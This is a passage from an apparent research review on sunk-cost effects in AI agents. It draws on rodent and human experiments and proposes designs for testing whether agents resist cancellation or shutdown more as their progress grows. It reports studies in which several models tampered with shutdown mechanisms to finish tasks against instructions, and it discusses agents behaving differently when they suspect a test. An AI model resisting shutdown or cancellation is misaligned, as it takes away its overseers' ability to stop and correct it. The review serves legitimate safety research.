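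An agent that decided at random whether to resist shutdown would be little improvement. Thornley answers that a capable agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run, so resisting only changes the odds. He argues that an agent without a preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose that at hour eight the agent could spend 1 unit to lower the chance of an immediate shutdown from 90% to 10%. An ordinary agent would expect to gain 0.8 × 90 − 1 = 71 units by resisting. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting leaves it 1 unit worse off whether or not the shutdown happens, so it doesn't resist, and the 90 units don't affect its choice. Thornley concedes that it could still block a shutdown by accident, for instance by building something on top of the only shutdown button.

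To train this behavior, developers reward the agent less if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. Its best policy is then to choose the length at random. Thorstad describes tests by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button made the game last longer. They scored each agent on neutrality, which was highest if it chose every length equally often. They also scored its usefulness by comparing the coins it collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

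Thorstad objects that the usefulness score leaves out a loss of performance. In one of his examples, the agent can extend a two-step game to five steps. An ordinary agent extends the game to reach both coins. A neutral agent does so only half the time, but it still gets the highest possible usefulness score because the score compares it only with games of the same length. Adding more coins that are reachable only in the longer game can make the loss arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

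The random choices should matter less in practice if Thornley is right that capable agents are never certain how long they will run, but part of the objection remains. Suppose that at hour eight the agent has an hour of computing budget left, and a one-minute request would probably extend it. The user would want the agent to ask. But the request takes a little of the agent's time and mainly helps by letting the agent run longer, so a neutral agent has no reason to make it. Someone else would have to look after the budget, or the report might never be finished.

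There is also a safety gap. Shutting an agent down changes how long it runs, but cancelling its task may not. If the user cancels the report at hour eight and gives the agent two hours of other work, that trajectory lasts ten hours, the same as the one in which the agent finishes the report. The agent can then prefer to finish the report, and the more progress it has made, the more it may be willing to give up to avoid the cancellation.

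## How can an experiment separate spent work from work at risk?

In the ten-hour task, the hours spent and the hours remaining always add up to ten, so watching more agents do it cannot show why an agent resists cancellation more strongly at hour eight. The reason could be the work it has already done or how close it is to finishing.

Tasks of different lengths break this link. With two hours left, an agent on a four-hour task has spent two hours, and an agent on a ten-hour task has spent eight. If the results are worth the same and a stop would destroy no work, both agents have the same amount to lose, so a forward-looking agent would behave the same way in either position. Neuroscientists have made this kind of comparison in animals and people. Their results started a debate about a second problem, that subjects that have spent a lot may have been different from the start.

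### Waiting for pellets and videos

Smithsonian magazine's *Both Mice and Men Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans* describes an experiment on mice, rats and people that Brian Sweis, Mark Thomas, David Redish and others at the University of Minnesota published in 2018. They put 32 hungry mice, and later 10 rats, in a maze with four "restaurants" that served pellets of different flavors. In each restaurant's offer zone, the pitch of a tone indicated how long the animal would wait for a pellet, up to 30 seconds. The animal could skip the offer or step into a wait zone, where the countdown began. If it left during the countdown, it got nothing. The people had 30 minutes to collect short videos of kittens, dancing, landscapes or bicycle crashes, and waited for each one in much the same way.

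Because the length of each offer was random, subjects with the same time remaining could have already waited for different lengths of time. Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, give the example of an animal that has waited 5 seconds of a 15-second offer and another that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second offer for the same pellet. Both have 10 seconds left. In all three species, the longer a subject had already waited, the less likely it was to quit when the time remaining was the same.

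Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, although it used up the same limited session. Sweis concluded that deciding whether to accept an offer and deciding whether to stick with it are separate processes, and that only time spent after committing counts as a sunk cost. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* applies a similar analysis to effort, sorting trials by how many times a mouse had pressed a lever and how many presses remained.

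### How attrition can imitate a sunk-cost effect

The experimenters chose the offers at random, but the animals chose which ones to accept and when to give up. In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) argue that these choices could produce the same curves even if sunk costs had no influence. They imagine an economist who queues for coffee on her way to work. How much she wants the coffee varies from day to day and while she stands in line. If she is still there after a long wait, it is probably one of the days when she wants it badly, so she will probably stay to the end, even though waiting has not made her want it more.

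Statisticians call this *attrition bias*. In a medical trial, for example, a treatment can look better than it is if the patients who do badly on it drop out.

To see the size of the effect, suppose a rat is keen on half of its trials and lukewarm on the other half. When keen, it accepts every offer and has a 1% chance of quitting in each second of the wait. When lukewarm, it accepts only offers with a wait of up to 18 seconds and has a 5% chance of quitting in each second. These chances stay the same however long it has waited.

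After 5 seconds of a 15-second offer, a few of the lukewarm trials have already ended, so the rat is keen in 55% of those still going. A keen rat has a 90% chance of waiting out the last 10 seconds and a lukewarm rat has a 60% chance, so the overall chance is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.60, or about 77%. After 15 seconds of a 25-second offer, 10 seconds also remain, but the chance is 90% because a lukewarm rat would have skipped the offer. The rat therefore appears to persist more after a longer wait, even though the time it has already waited doesn't affect its decision.

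Most of this difference comes from the rat's choice of offers. If the rat had to accept every offer, its chance of finishing after 15 seconds would be about 80%. That is still above 77%, because more of the lukewarm trials would have ended during the longer wait.

Ott and colleagues built a more realistic model. Their simulated animal's willingness to wait varies around 18 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The animal accepts an offer if its willingness exceeds the wait. During the countdown, its willingness moves up or down at random each second, and the animal quits if it falls below the number of seconds remaining. The model contains no term for time already spent, yet a million simulated trials reproduced the pattern that Sweis and the others had reported.

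The same bias would affect a study that compared AI agents by sorting their logs. Suppose a developer finds that agents stopped in their eighth hour objected more often than agents stopped in their first. The runs that reached the eighth hour exclude those in which the agent had already given up or hit a fatal error, so a larger share of them probably had good prospects. Zhao objects to inferring a falling failure rate from a mixture of easy and hard tasks because the same kind of selection occurs there.

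### The reply, and what is still in dispute

Redish and colleagues accept that the model produces an apparent sunk-cost effect, but deny that attrition is the cause. In simulations, they measured attrition as the rise over time in the average starting willingness of the animals still waiting. Across 36 combinations of the model's two noise levels, the size of the apparent effect had no linear relationship with this measure. When they made the simulated animals accept every offer, attrition fell, but the effect was at least as strong as before.

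They trace the effect to two other features of the model. The willingness needed to stay falls by one second for every second of waiting, and an animal's actual willingness can drift upward without limit. The effect disappeared when they removed both features, so they argue that the model was built to be sensitive to time spent.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the measure covers only the willingness an animal starts with. Ott and colleagues also argue that selection continues during the wait, since animals whose willingness drifts upward last longer. Forcing an animal to accept every offer may not remove the selection, because an animal that judges the offered wait too long can quit a moment later. The falling threshold is the time remaining, so with 10 seconds to go it is 10 seconds, whether the animal has waited 5 seconds or 15. Someone who knew the simulated animal's present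 willingness and the time remaining could not predict its next move any better by learning how long it had waited.

Part of the disagreement is about how to define a sunk-cost effect. Redish and colleagues count any rise in commitment with time spent as sensitivity to sunk costs, and the model meets that definition. It does not meet a stricter one, in which the time spent must itself cause the effect when everything ahead is equal.

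Their comparison with real animals is better evidence. For 208 mice and 46 rats, they estimated how much each animal's willingness varied, based on how sharply it switched from accepting short offers to skipping long ones. They then checked whether the model, given that amount of variation, matched the animal's other behavior. In every group, it failed on at least one of two measures: the size of the sunk-cost effect, or the way the chance of staying to the end depended on the length of the offer. In the mice, it matched the sunk-cost effect reasonably well but was badly wrong on the other measure. That counts against this particular model, but Ott and colleagues had not claimed that it explained everything the animals did, and a better model of varying motivation might fit.

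Other findings fit both explanations. The effect appears mainly in bad deals, when the remaining wait is still longer than the animal would normally accept. Redish and colleagues suggest that quitting a bad deal means admitting a mistake, which becomes harder as the mistake grows. But when Ott and colleagues simulated their model, it also produced a larger effect in bad deals. In another experiment, rats that could predict each delay showed a weaker effect. These rats also chose more consistently, and attrition produces a weaker effect when motivation varies less.

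Kazinka, MacDonald and Redish (2021) ran the video task online in *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay*. They found the sunk-cost effect among participants whose choices were otherwise economically sensible. In a second version, participants had to click a button within two seconds whenever it changed to a darker yellow. The effect disappeared, as one would expect if people must notice the time they are spending before it can influence them. Attrition could explain the disappearance only with a further assumption, such as that distracted people reconsider their choices less often. The analysis also pooled everyone's trials, so patient people may have supplied more of the observations after long waits.

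Ott and colleagues proposed an experiment in which the experimenter, at a random moment during the wait, replaces the remaining time with a new, randomly chosen one. In their simulations, this removed the apparent effect of time spent in an animal that ignored it, but revealed the effect in one whose willingness to wait grew by a second for every second it waited. Redish and colleagues responded with simulations and new analyses of existing data rather than running the experiment. The proposal assumes that whatever made the animal accept the old offer no longer affects it after the change. But a rat that was unusually hungry before the change will probably still be hungry afterward, and the less hungry rats will already have left.

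### Assigning the past instead of observing it

Ideally, the subjects would have no say in how much they had spent. Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues came closer to this with people in *Throwing good effort after bad*. In two experiments, 36 and 89 participants chose whether to do mental arithmetic to advance imaginary projects. They could see how hard the next problem would be and the project's chance of success, which did not depend on whether they got the answer right. Some projects ended after one problem. Others turned out to need a second, and participants could then continue or abandon them.

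People were much more willing to work on a project they had already worked on. In the first experiment, for a problem of average difficulty and a 50% chance of success, the fitted model gives a typical participant about a 75% chance of agreeing if they had done no earlier work, and 93% after an easy first problem. A hard first problem increased the chance further only when the second problem was also hard.

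But participants reached the second decision only if they had agreed to the first. Someone who accepts a hard problem is probably more willing than average to do hard problems at that moment, which could explain why the extra effect appeared only when the second problem was hard. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention that people might have been more confident about a hard problem after just solving one. They add that effort is difficult to separate from the time it takes.

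With software, an experimenter can remove the first decision. An agent's past on a task is in its context and files, so the experimenter can prepare several pasts and assign them at random to fresh copies of the agent. No copy can quit before the measured choice, so on average the groups differ only in the past they received. If the agents do the early work themselves, the experimenter should assign each run to a group before it starts and give the agent no chance to stop early. The analysis must still include runs that crash, because leaving them out would bring attrition back.

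### Three factors and their predictions

The main comparison needs three factors: the work spent, the work remaining, and whether the agent's state is saved. Suppose each finished task is worth 100 units and each hour of work costs 5, as before. The agent learns that a stop is coming. There is a 50% chance that the stop will be a cancellation, and a 50% chance that the task will restart from whatever was saved. The expected loss is then

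½ × (100 − 5 × hours left) + ½ × (5 × hours to redo)

If everything is saved, no hours of work have to be redone. In the table, redoing unsaved work is assumed to take as long as doing it the first time.

| Hours spent | Hours left | State saved? | Loss to a forward-looking agent | Resistance if only spent work matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | yes | 45 | weaker |
| 8 | 2 | yes | 45 | stronger |
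| 2 | 8 | yes | 30 | weaker |
| 8 | 8 | yes | 30 | stronger |
| 2 | 2 | no | 50 | weaker |
| 8 | 2 | no | 65 | stronger |
| 2 | 8 | no | 35 | weaker |
| 8 | 8 | no | 50 | stronger |

The rows with saved work provide the clearest test. In them, a forward-looking agent should resist equally after two hours and after eight if the same amount of work remains. It should resist more when less work remains and when the work is unsaved. An agent that responds only to spent work should resist more after eight hours regardless of how much work remains or whether it is saved. When nothing is saved, both kinds of agent resist more after eight hours, so an experiment with only unsaved work could not distinguish them.

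A real agent may respond to both spent work and work at risk. To measure how much each factor matters, the experimenter could let the agent pay a fee to prevent the stop, and vary the fee between runs. A forward-looking agent should pay whenever the fee is less than what it would lose from the stop. Suppose that with saved work and two hours left, agents pay up to 47 units after two hours of work and up to 53 after eight. The extra 30 units of spent work raised their limit by 6 units, or 0.2 per unit spent. The range of fees matters because a forward-looking agent would always pay 25 units and never pay 70, so a test at either fee would show no effect of either factor.

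Even a clear effect in the saved rows would not prove that the agent made a mistake, since an agent whose goal penalizes wasting its own work would show the same effect. To check for such a goal, the experimenter could also offer the agent new tasks likely to waste its work and see whether it turns them down.

An experiment can also separate spent work from the time needed to redo it. Suppose the agent's first calculation takes two hours on a fast computer or eight on a slow one, and the experimenter picks the computer at random. Both groups end up with the same output and finish the task on the fast computer, so either could recover lost output in two hours. With two hours left, both would lose 50 units from the stop, although the group that started on the slow computer has spent 30 units more.

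This experiment would need many runs. If 20% of agents pay a certain fee after two hours and 30% pay it after eight, an experimenter needs about 290 runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The runs should also cover many different tasks, because a result from one task, even over a thousand runs, might be peculiar to that task.

### What else changes with a longer history

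An agent that has worked for eight hours usually has more text in its context than one that has worked for two. The extra text alone could change its behavior, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early. An experiment can give every agent a summary of the same length and change only the number of hours. Or it can vary the length of the text separately, by adding routine tool output to half of the short histories and half of the long ones. Adding it only to the short histories would be risky, since people in the online video task stopped showing the effect when they had something else to attend to.

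A long history may also be evidence about the task. After eight hours without a result, an agent might infer that the problem has no solution, or that only a few possibilities are left to check. The experimenter should therefore tell every agent how much work remains and how likely it is to succeed, and give it reason to trust those figures. The slow computer helps because it explains the extra hours without suggesting that the task is difficult. As a check, the experimenter can ask separate copies of the agent, with the same histories, to estimate their chance of finishing, so that the question cannot influence the choice under study. If the estimates differ between the groups, a forward-looking agent might also choose differently.

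The agent must also believe that its saved work is safe. If it doubts the checkpoint, it still has a reason to avoid a restart, and that reason grows with the amount of work it has done. This would look like a sunk-cost effect in the rows where there should be none. Letting every agent restore a file from the checkpoint early in the task would reduce the doubt.

Finally, an agent may suspect that it is being tested. A history that claims eight hours of work but contains only a page of text is unconvincing, and a suspicious agent might accept the stop to make a good impression. If short histories look more realistic than long ones, this suspicion could hide a real effect or create a false one. Records of actual runs would be more convincing, though more expensive. The experimenter can also ask agents after their choice whether they thought the situation was real and compare answers across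 groups. But discarding the runs in which agents were suspicious would be a mistake. If the length of the history affects which agents become suspicious, the remaining groups are no longer random, and the comparison has the same weakness as the one between rats that stayed in the wait zone.

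## Do language models treat spent work as a reason to continue?

The easiest way to test a language model for a sunk-cost effect is to describe a failing investment and ask whether to put in more money. The model has done no work and has nothing to lose, so this test shows only how it answers questions about sunk costs. Other experiments put the model partway through a task by giving it a record of earlier steps or letting it build up progress in a game. So far the two approaches have produced rather different results.

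### Choices about a described investment

*Escalation of commitment* means putting more into a failing course of action because one is already committed to it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw had people divide a company's research money between two divisions. They gave a division the most money when they had chosen to fund it earlier and it had then done badly.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted this experiment for OpenAI's o4-mini and ran 6,500 trials in four studies. In the first study, the company had already put $10 million into one of its two divisions, and the model divided another $20 million between them. The model had chosen the first division itself in half of the 2,000 trials, and a predecessor had chosen it in the other half. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that the model then gave to that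 same division.

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 14.41 | 4.65 |
| A predecessor | 14.19 | 5.18 |

The model moved money away from a failing division, and it moved slightly more when it had made the first choice itself, which is the opposite of Staw's result. But the company had spent the same $10 million in every trial, so the study tests the effect of responsibility for a past choice and can't show whether a larger past investment would have led the model to invest more. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt also warned it that its job depended on sound judgment, which may have made it more cautious.

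In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. It never supported a plan to put more money into a division that had done badly. But it also supported only 12.6% of the plans to move money out of such a division, so it may have tended not to support the vice president's plans after a bad result, whichever way the money moved.

In the third study, two agents exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money, always after a bad result. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46.2% of trials when one agent decided and the other advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. The past investment was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the difference. The paper also gives 46.2% and 99.2% as the average share of the money each group gave one division. That would make the overall average about 73%, but the paper reports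 48.7%. It is hard to give the 99.2% much weight until someone explains this discrepancy.

In the fourth study, the prompt cast the model as a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years while it declined. The executive was getting divorced, had a child's college tuition to pay, might lose the job, and held stock options tied to the failing division. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave this division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

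The stock options give the executive a forward-looking reason to favor the division if more investment would raise their value. A newcomer with the same options would have the same reason. The prompt also told the model to weigh the decision as a leader facing sunk costs. Barkett and colleagues compared the result only with an even split, and had no comparison group without the twenty years or the options. The study shows that a role with enough of these pressures can make o4-mini favor a failing division, but not which part of the role was responsible.

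Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, isolated past spending more directly by asking gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, whether to continue a project. Some prompts included a sentence about earlier investment and others left it out. The twelve conditions, each with 160 trials, varied whether the prompt named the experiment, whether the project came from the textbook version or was newly invented, and whether the model had an agreeable persona, a skeptical one or none. In nine conditions, the sentence made no difference to how often the model chose to continue. In the other three, the difference was at most 1.9 percentage points, compared with about 35 points in people.

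The prompts also stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model therefore probably gave the same answer almost every time, so a weak tendency to continue would have been hard to detect. Testing projects that were nearly worth continuing would be more informative.

The same model does reproduce some other well-known effects when a prompt names them. In a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several scripted participants gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The model never agreed with them when the prompt described an ordinary group task, but it agreed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt called the task a replication of Asch's experiment. Naming the sunk-cost experiment had no comparable effect, so the model was not simply reproducing the published result of any experiment the prompt named.

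Counting answers can also miss an influence that is too weak to change them. Jev, a commercial decision model, chooses from a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it an investment problem from Arkes and Blumer's original research and an adapted version, each with and without a prior investment. Jev chose not to invest in all 2,000 responses. But in the original problem, the prior investment raised the average probability Jev gave to investing from 1% to between 6% and 7%, depending on the order of the options. In the adapted version, it rose from 0% to just over 9%.

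Jev always chooses the most probable option, so increases of this size can't change its answer when the probability of investing starts near zero. They could matter more in a closer decision. In the original problem, a prior investment raised the odds of investing about sixfold. The same increase in odds would raise a probability of 20% to about 60% and change the answer. Imperatrice and colleagues did not test a case like this, and the effect might be weaker there.

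They also cite mixed results from earlier research. One study found little sensitivity to sunk costs, while another found effects whose strength and direction varied between models and conditions. Some benchmarks combine several biases in one score, so they can't isolate the effect of sunk costs. For example, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models on a set of judgment problems that mixed sunk costs with anchoring, neglect of base rates and a preference for the status quo. Prompts meant to reduce bias made the models' judgments slightly less accurate on this set, but the result doesn't show whether a warning specifically about sunk costs would help or hurt.

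### Ten steps down a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, put the past work into the agent's own record. They created 200 small collections of fictional documents, each with a question that took four documents to answer. One question is which organization the curator of the "Norwick Trials" founded. The correct route goes from the event to the curator's delegation, then to the curator's biography and the founding record. A false trail starts with the organizing committee and leads to a person and a company unrelated to the answer.

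Before an agent began, Xiao and Yu put ten searches along the false trail into its context. The searches looked like the agent's own, and the results were those the search tool would have returned. In a comparison condition, the ten searches were for irrelevant documents, and the record was within 5% of the same length. In both conditions, the user then told the agent to continue where it had left off, and it could make up to twelve more tool calls. A run counted as a *switch* if at least one search returned a page on which most of the documents belonged to the correct route.

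With no history, all nine models switched in every run. The next table shows how often they switched with each kind of history. The drop is in percentage points, with its 95% confidence interval in parentheses.

| Model | After neutral history | After dead end | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 (−1.9 to 1.9) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 (0.9 to 7.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% | 5.0 (2.1 to 9.0) |
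| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 (3.3 to 11.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 (4.0 to 12.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% | 8.0 (4.4 to 12.6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% | 15.0 (10.3 to 20.6) |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 (12.4 to 23.4) |
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 (55.3 to 70.1) |

Only Qwen3-Next switched less often after the neutral history, so a longer context alone did not make most of these agents switch less. The rest of the drop in switching must come from what the dead-end history contained. Still, every agent except Qwen3-Next left the dead end in more than four out of five runs.

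### Valuing the work or following the pattern?

An agent might stay on the false trail because it has already put ten searches into it. But the two histories also give the agent different information. The dead-end history contains names connected with the event in the question, and nothing in it shows that they won't lead to the answer. An agent could reasonably think that one more search about the organizing committee might produce the answer. It would then be continuing because it misjudged what further searches could find, like the agent that mistakes an unsolvable puzzle for a fault search.

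The agent may instead be continuing a pattern, since ten searches about a committee in its context make an eleventh more likely. The instruction to continue from where it left off makes another search more likely still. If so, the agent would repeat the pattern without weighing either the work already done or the chance of success.

If the amount of spent work matters, a longer history should have a larger effect. Xiao and Yu also tried dead-end histories of two and five steps. Qwen3-Next switched far less often after only two steps, while the other models showed smaller declines or none over the whole range. A large response to two searches looks more like following a lead or continuing a pattern than valuing an investment, although an agent that valued past work might not value it in proportion to its amount.

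They also tested whether it mattered who had done the work. The agent received a written summary of the false trail instead of the full record, introduced either as its own work so far or as notes from a previous assistant. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference. The largest measured difference was in Qwen3-Next, which switched 8 points less often after someone else's work than after its own. An agent reluctant to abandon its own investment would switch less often after its own work.

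This is evidence against the escalation Staw found, which depends on being responsible for the earlier choice. It is weaker evidence against a general dislike of waste, since people can also dislike seeing someone else's effort wasted. The summaries may also hold agents back less than the full records did. For three of the models, the difference was exactly zero, as one would expect if almost every run switched after either summary, leaving little room for the label to have an effect.

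The same experiments show that a suggestion can redirect an agent's searches even when the agent has put no work into it. In a separate set of document collections, when the user added a wrong guess about the answer, the share of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs that found any evidence for the right answer fell by 55.5 percentage points. After ten dead-end searches, its switch rate fell by only 3.6 percentage points. The two numbers measure different things, but a wrong guess can clearly misdirect this model without a large investment of work.

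The models' tendency to follow suggestions can't be the whole explanation either. A wrong guess had no detectable effect on the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, yet all three switched less often after a dead end, and Opus 5 had one of the larger drops. These models may treat a record of their own actions differently from a guess that the user has asked them to check.

In a smaller exploratory test, the agents did the early work themselves. For the first five searches, the tool returned pages that steered them toward the false trail, then it worked normally. Many runs ended before the agent made a normal search. Among the rest, between 49% and 99% switched, depending on the model. Qwen3-Next, which had rarely switched after the prefilled dead end, did so in 24 of 25 runs.

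Those 25 runs were only an eighth of the total, so attrition complicates this result as it does the studies of waiting rats. An agent that keeps searching after five unhelpful results may already doubt the trail it is on. Opus 5's results are easier to interpret because nearly all of its runs reached a normal search. It switched in about 85% of them, almost exactly as often as after the prefilled history. This is some evidence that a prefilled history can substitute for a real one, but the two tests used different numbers of steps, and the exploratory test had no neutral comparison.

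A further experiment could give every agent the same names and documents but vary how many searches it took to find them. If agents pursued these leads for longer after ten searches than after one, the leads themselves could not explain the difference.

### A game in which switching destroys progress

In the search experiment, an agent that changed direction lost nothing, because the earlier results were still in its context. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a player who switches goals loses all progress on the current one. The player fills a fishing net with crabs, octopuses or fish. On each turn, the game offers a certain number of each animal and the player takes one kind. Switching to a different kind empties the net before the new animals go in. Each full net is worth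 a point, and the offers change over time, sometimes suddenly.

Suppose a net holds 20 animals and the player has caught 12 crabs. If the game offers two crabs a turn, the player needs four more turns to fill the net. If it offers five fish a turn, starting again with fish also takes four turns, so the choices are equal. If the offer rises to seven fish, starting again takes only three turns, so the player should switch despite losing the 12 crabs.

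The real offers vary, so Molinaro and colleagues calculated the value of switching with a model that searches through possible future turns. They then found each player's *indifference point*, which is how much better switching must be than staying before the player is equally likely to do either. It is 0 for an optimal player, positive for one that persists too long, and negative for one that gives up too soon. Each language model played 40 games.

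| Player | Average indifference point | Average nets filled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 |

GPT-5 persisted beyond the optimum more than people did and filled fewer nets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched too rarely for Molinaro and colleagues to calculate an indifference point. It abandoned its first choice in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each of those.

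The calculation already counts the animals that a switch would lose. A positive score therefore means the player persists more than protecting its progress would justify, which makes this game a better test of the investment reading than the business scenarios. But a player could also get a positive score by underestimating the other offers or by repeating its last choice out of habit. If the animals in the net caused the bias, it should grow as the net fills. The published comparison doesn't test this, because it gives only one indifference point for each player's whole game.

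There is some evidence that language models repeat choices out of habit. In the main experiment of the same study, players chose which of six potions to brew on each turn, and changing potions did not destroy any progress. People chose the same potion as on the previous turn 54% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B did so more often. GPT-5 mostly repeated recipes that worked, which is a sensible way to succeed. But when GPT-5.4 played through a web page, it tended to repeat the same potions and ingredients whether or not they worked. That kind of repetition could look like attachment to partial progress.

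### Giving up too soon

Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments with people, made the opposite mistake of emptying its nets too readily, and it filled only about half as many as people did. It often failed to name an available option and had to try again, so its switching may have been erratic rather than the result of a preference for starting over.

Developers also worry about agents that stop early. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that coordinates many agents on research projects, and lists limited persistence among the weaknesses that current models may have. It gives this as a reason for the system's design but does not measure it. The coding agents that handed solvable repair tasks to a human are a more specific example of stopping early.

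Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to continue too long on some tasks and stop too early on others. It almost never left its first goal in the fishing game, but it tended to finish Anthropic's long tasks too early. A sunk-cost effect would push it toward continuing in both situations. How long it keeps going seems to depend heavily on the task, so a single persistence score would do little to predict its behavior on a new one.

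### From textbook cases to half-finished tasks

Models deciding alone about a described investment mostly abandon the bad project, but several stay with a poor course for too long when they are partway through a task. This is possibly because a described case is easier to recognize. Language models were probably trained on many explanations of the sunk-cost fallacy, and a prompt about money already spent on a doomed project resembles those explanations much more closely than a list of ten failed searches does.

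Results on a familiar example can mislead. The *conjunction fallacy* is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Jev avoided it in all 500 responses to the textbook version of a problem but made it in all 500 responses to an adapted version. New wording alone did not produce a similar change on sunk-cost problems. Jev still refused to invest in the adapted sunk-cost problem, and earlier spending affected gpt-oss-120B no more on invented projects than on textbook ones. If recognition is the explanation, the models must recognize the general form of the problem as well as the famous example.

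The results could also differ because the studies tested different models. None of the models that answered the investment questions took part in the search experiment or the fishing game. O4-mini might do badly after a prefilled dead end, or Qwen3-Next might confidently recommend putting more money into a failing project in a business scenario. The next step is to give the same models both kinds of test. Until someone does, a model's sensible answer about a failing factory is weak evidence of what it will do eight hours into writing a report.

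The designs also differ in what they can separate.

| Experiment | What changes about the past | Context length matched? | Does switching or quitting destroy work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkett and colleagues, first study | who made the earlier choice | no | never |
| Bose | whether money was already spent | no | never |
| Imperatrice and colleagues | whether money was already spent | no | never |
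| Xiao and Yu | dead-end or neutral searches | yes | never |
| Molinaro and colleagues | progress builds up during play | no | always |

Only the search experiment controls for the length of the context, which matters most when the past consists of many steps rather than an extra sentence. No experiment in the table compares the same agent with its work saved and with its work at risk. The fishing game comes closest, because a player who leaves a goal does lose something, but the player can never set a half-full net aside and return to it. The results therefore can't show how much of an agent's persistence would disappear if its progress were safe.

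In all these experiments, the model also decides for itself whether to continue, and nobody tries to stop it. An agent that spends too long on an unproductive approach might still stop at once when its user asks, and one that readily abandons a bad investment might object to losing a good one.

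## Do shutdown tests show resistance growing with progress?

Unlike those experiments, shutdown tests include an outside attempt to stop the agent. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials in which a language model had a simple task and faced a shutdown before it could finish. Several of the thirteen models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even though their instructions explicitly told them not to.

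The task was a short series of arithmetic problems, and the warning came after the first few, so these models had done almost no work by then. Their behavior shows that an agent can resist strongly without having invested much. The trials did not vary how much work came before the warning, so they can't show whether an agent would resist more after doing more work.

### When the task is already finished

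Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, solving the problems or allowing the shutdown. They built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate cooperation as non-compliance. When they mentioned a possible shutdown in the instructions and asked the model to allow it, the model cooperated at once in 84% of 1,000 runs. When they made clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it cooperated in all 1,000. It did so again in all 1,000 when they added that a newer model would replace it.

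In another version, the researchers kept the original instructions but sent the shutdown request only after the model had submitted its answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. The models had done more work by then than when they had resisted, so completed work alone was not enough to make them resist. This is only weak evidence against a sunk-cost effect, since people who show the effect don't keep working on a finished project either. Submitting the answers also removed both the remaining work and the risk of losing unsubmitted answers, so the result doesn't separate their effects.

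When Gemini had been asked in advance to allow the shutdown but did not cooperate at once, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to complete its main task, or at least avoid losing its progress. When it had not been asked in advance, it often tried to submit early or save its results. Under the strict scoring rule, these attempts count as non-compliance, just like attempts to prevent the shutdown.

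Unclear instructions don't rule out an instrumental reason to stay running. They can leave the arithmetic with more weight than the request to stop.

A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, repeated parts of both studies with o4-mini. The model interfered with the shutdown in 15 of 100 runs under the original instructions, compared with 23.4% in the trials by Schlatter and colleagues. It did not interfere in any of 100 runs under the clarified instructions. The participant's list of experiments still to try includes having a user encourage the model to save its work.

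### Stop requests along a recorded trajectory

Biyani and colleagues come closest to measuring resistance at different stages of a task. In their method, ShutdownMod, they cut off the record of an agent's work at a chosen point, insert a request to stop, and ask a model to respond. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (recordings of developers working with coding agents). They tested seven models with six versions of the request at ten positions per task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

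The model could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. Postponing, refusing or trying to continue the task counted as non-compliance. The controller blocked any further work, so the tests measure the model's immediate response, not whether it would keep resisting.

This design avoids the attrition problem in the studies of waiting rats because the experimenters choose each position at random and the model can't quit before the request arrives.

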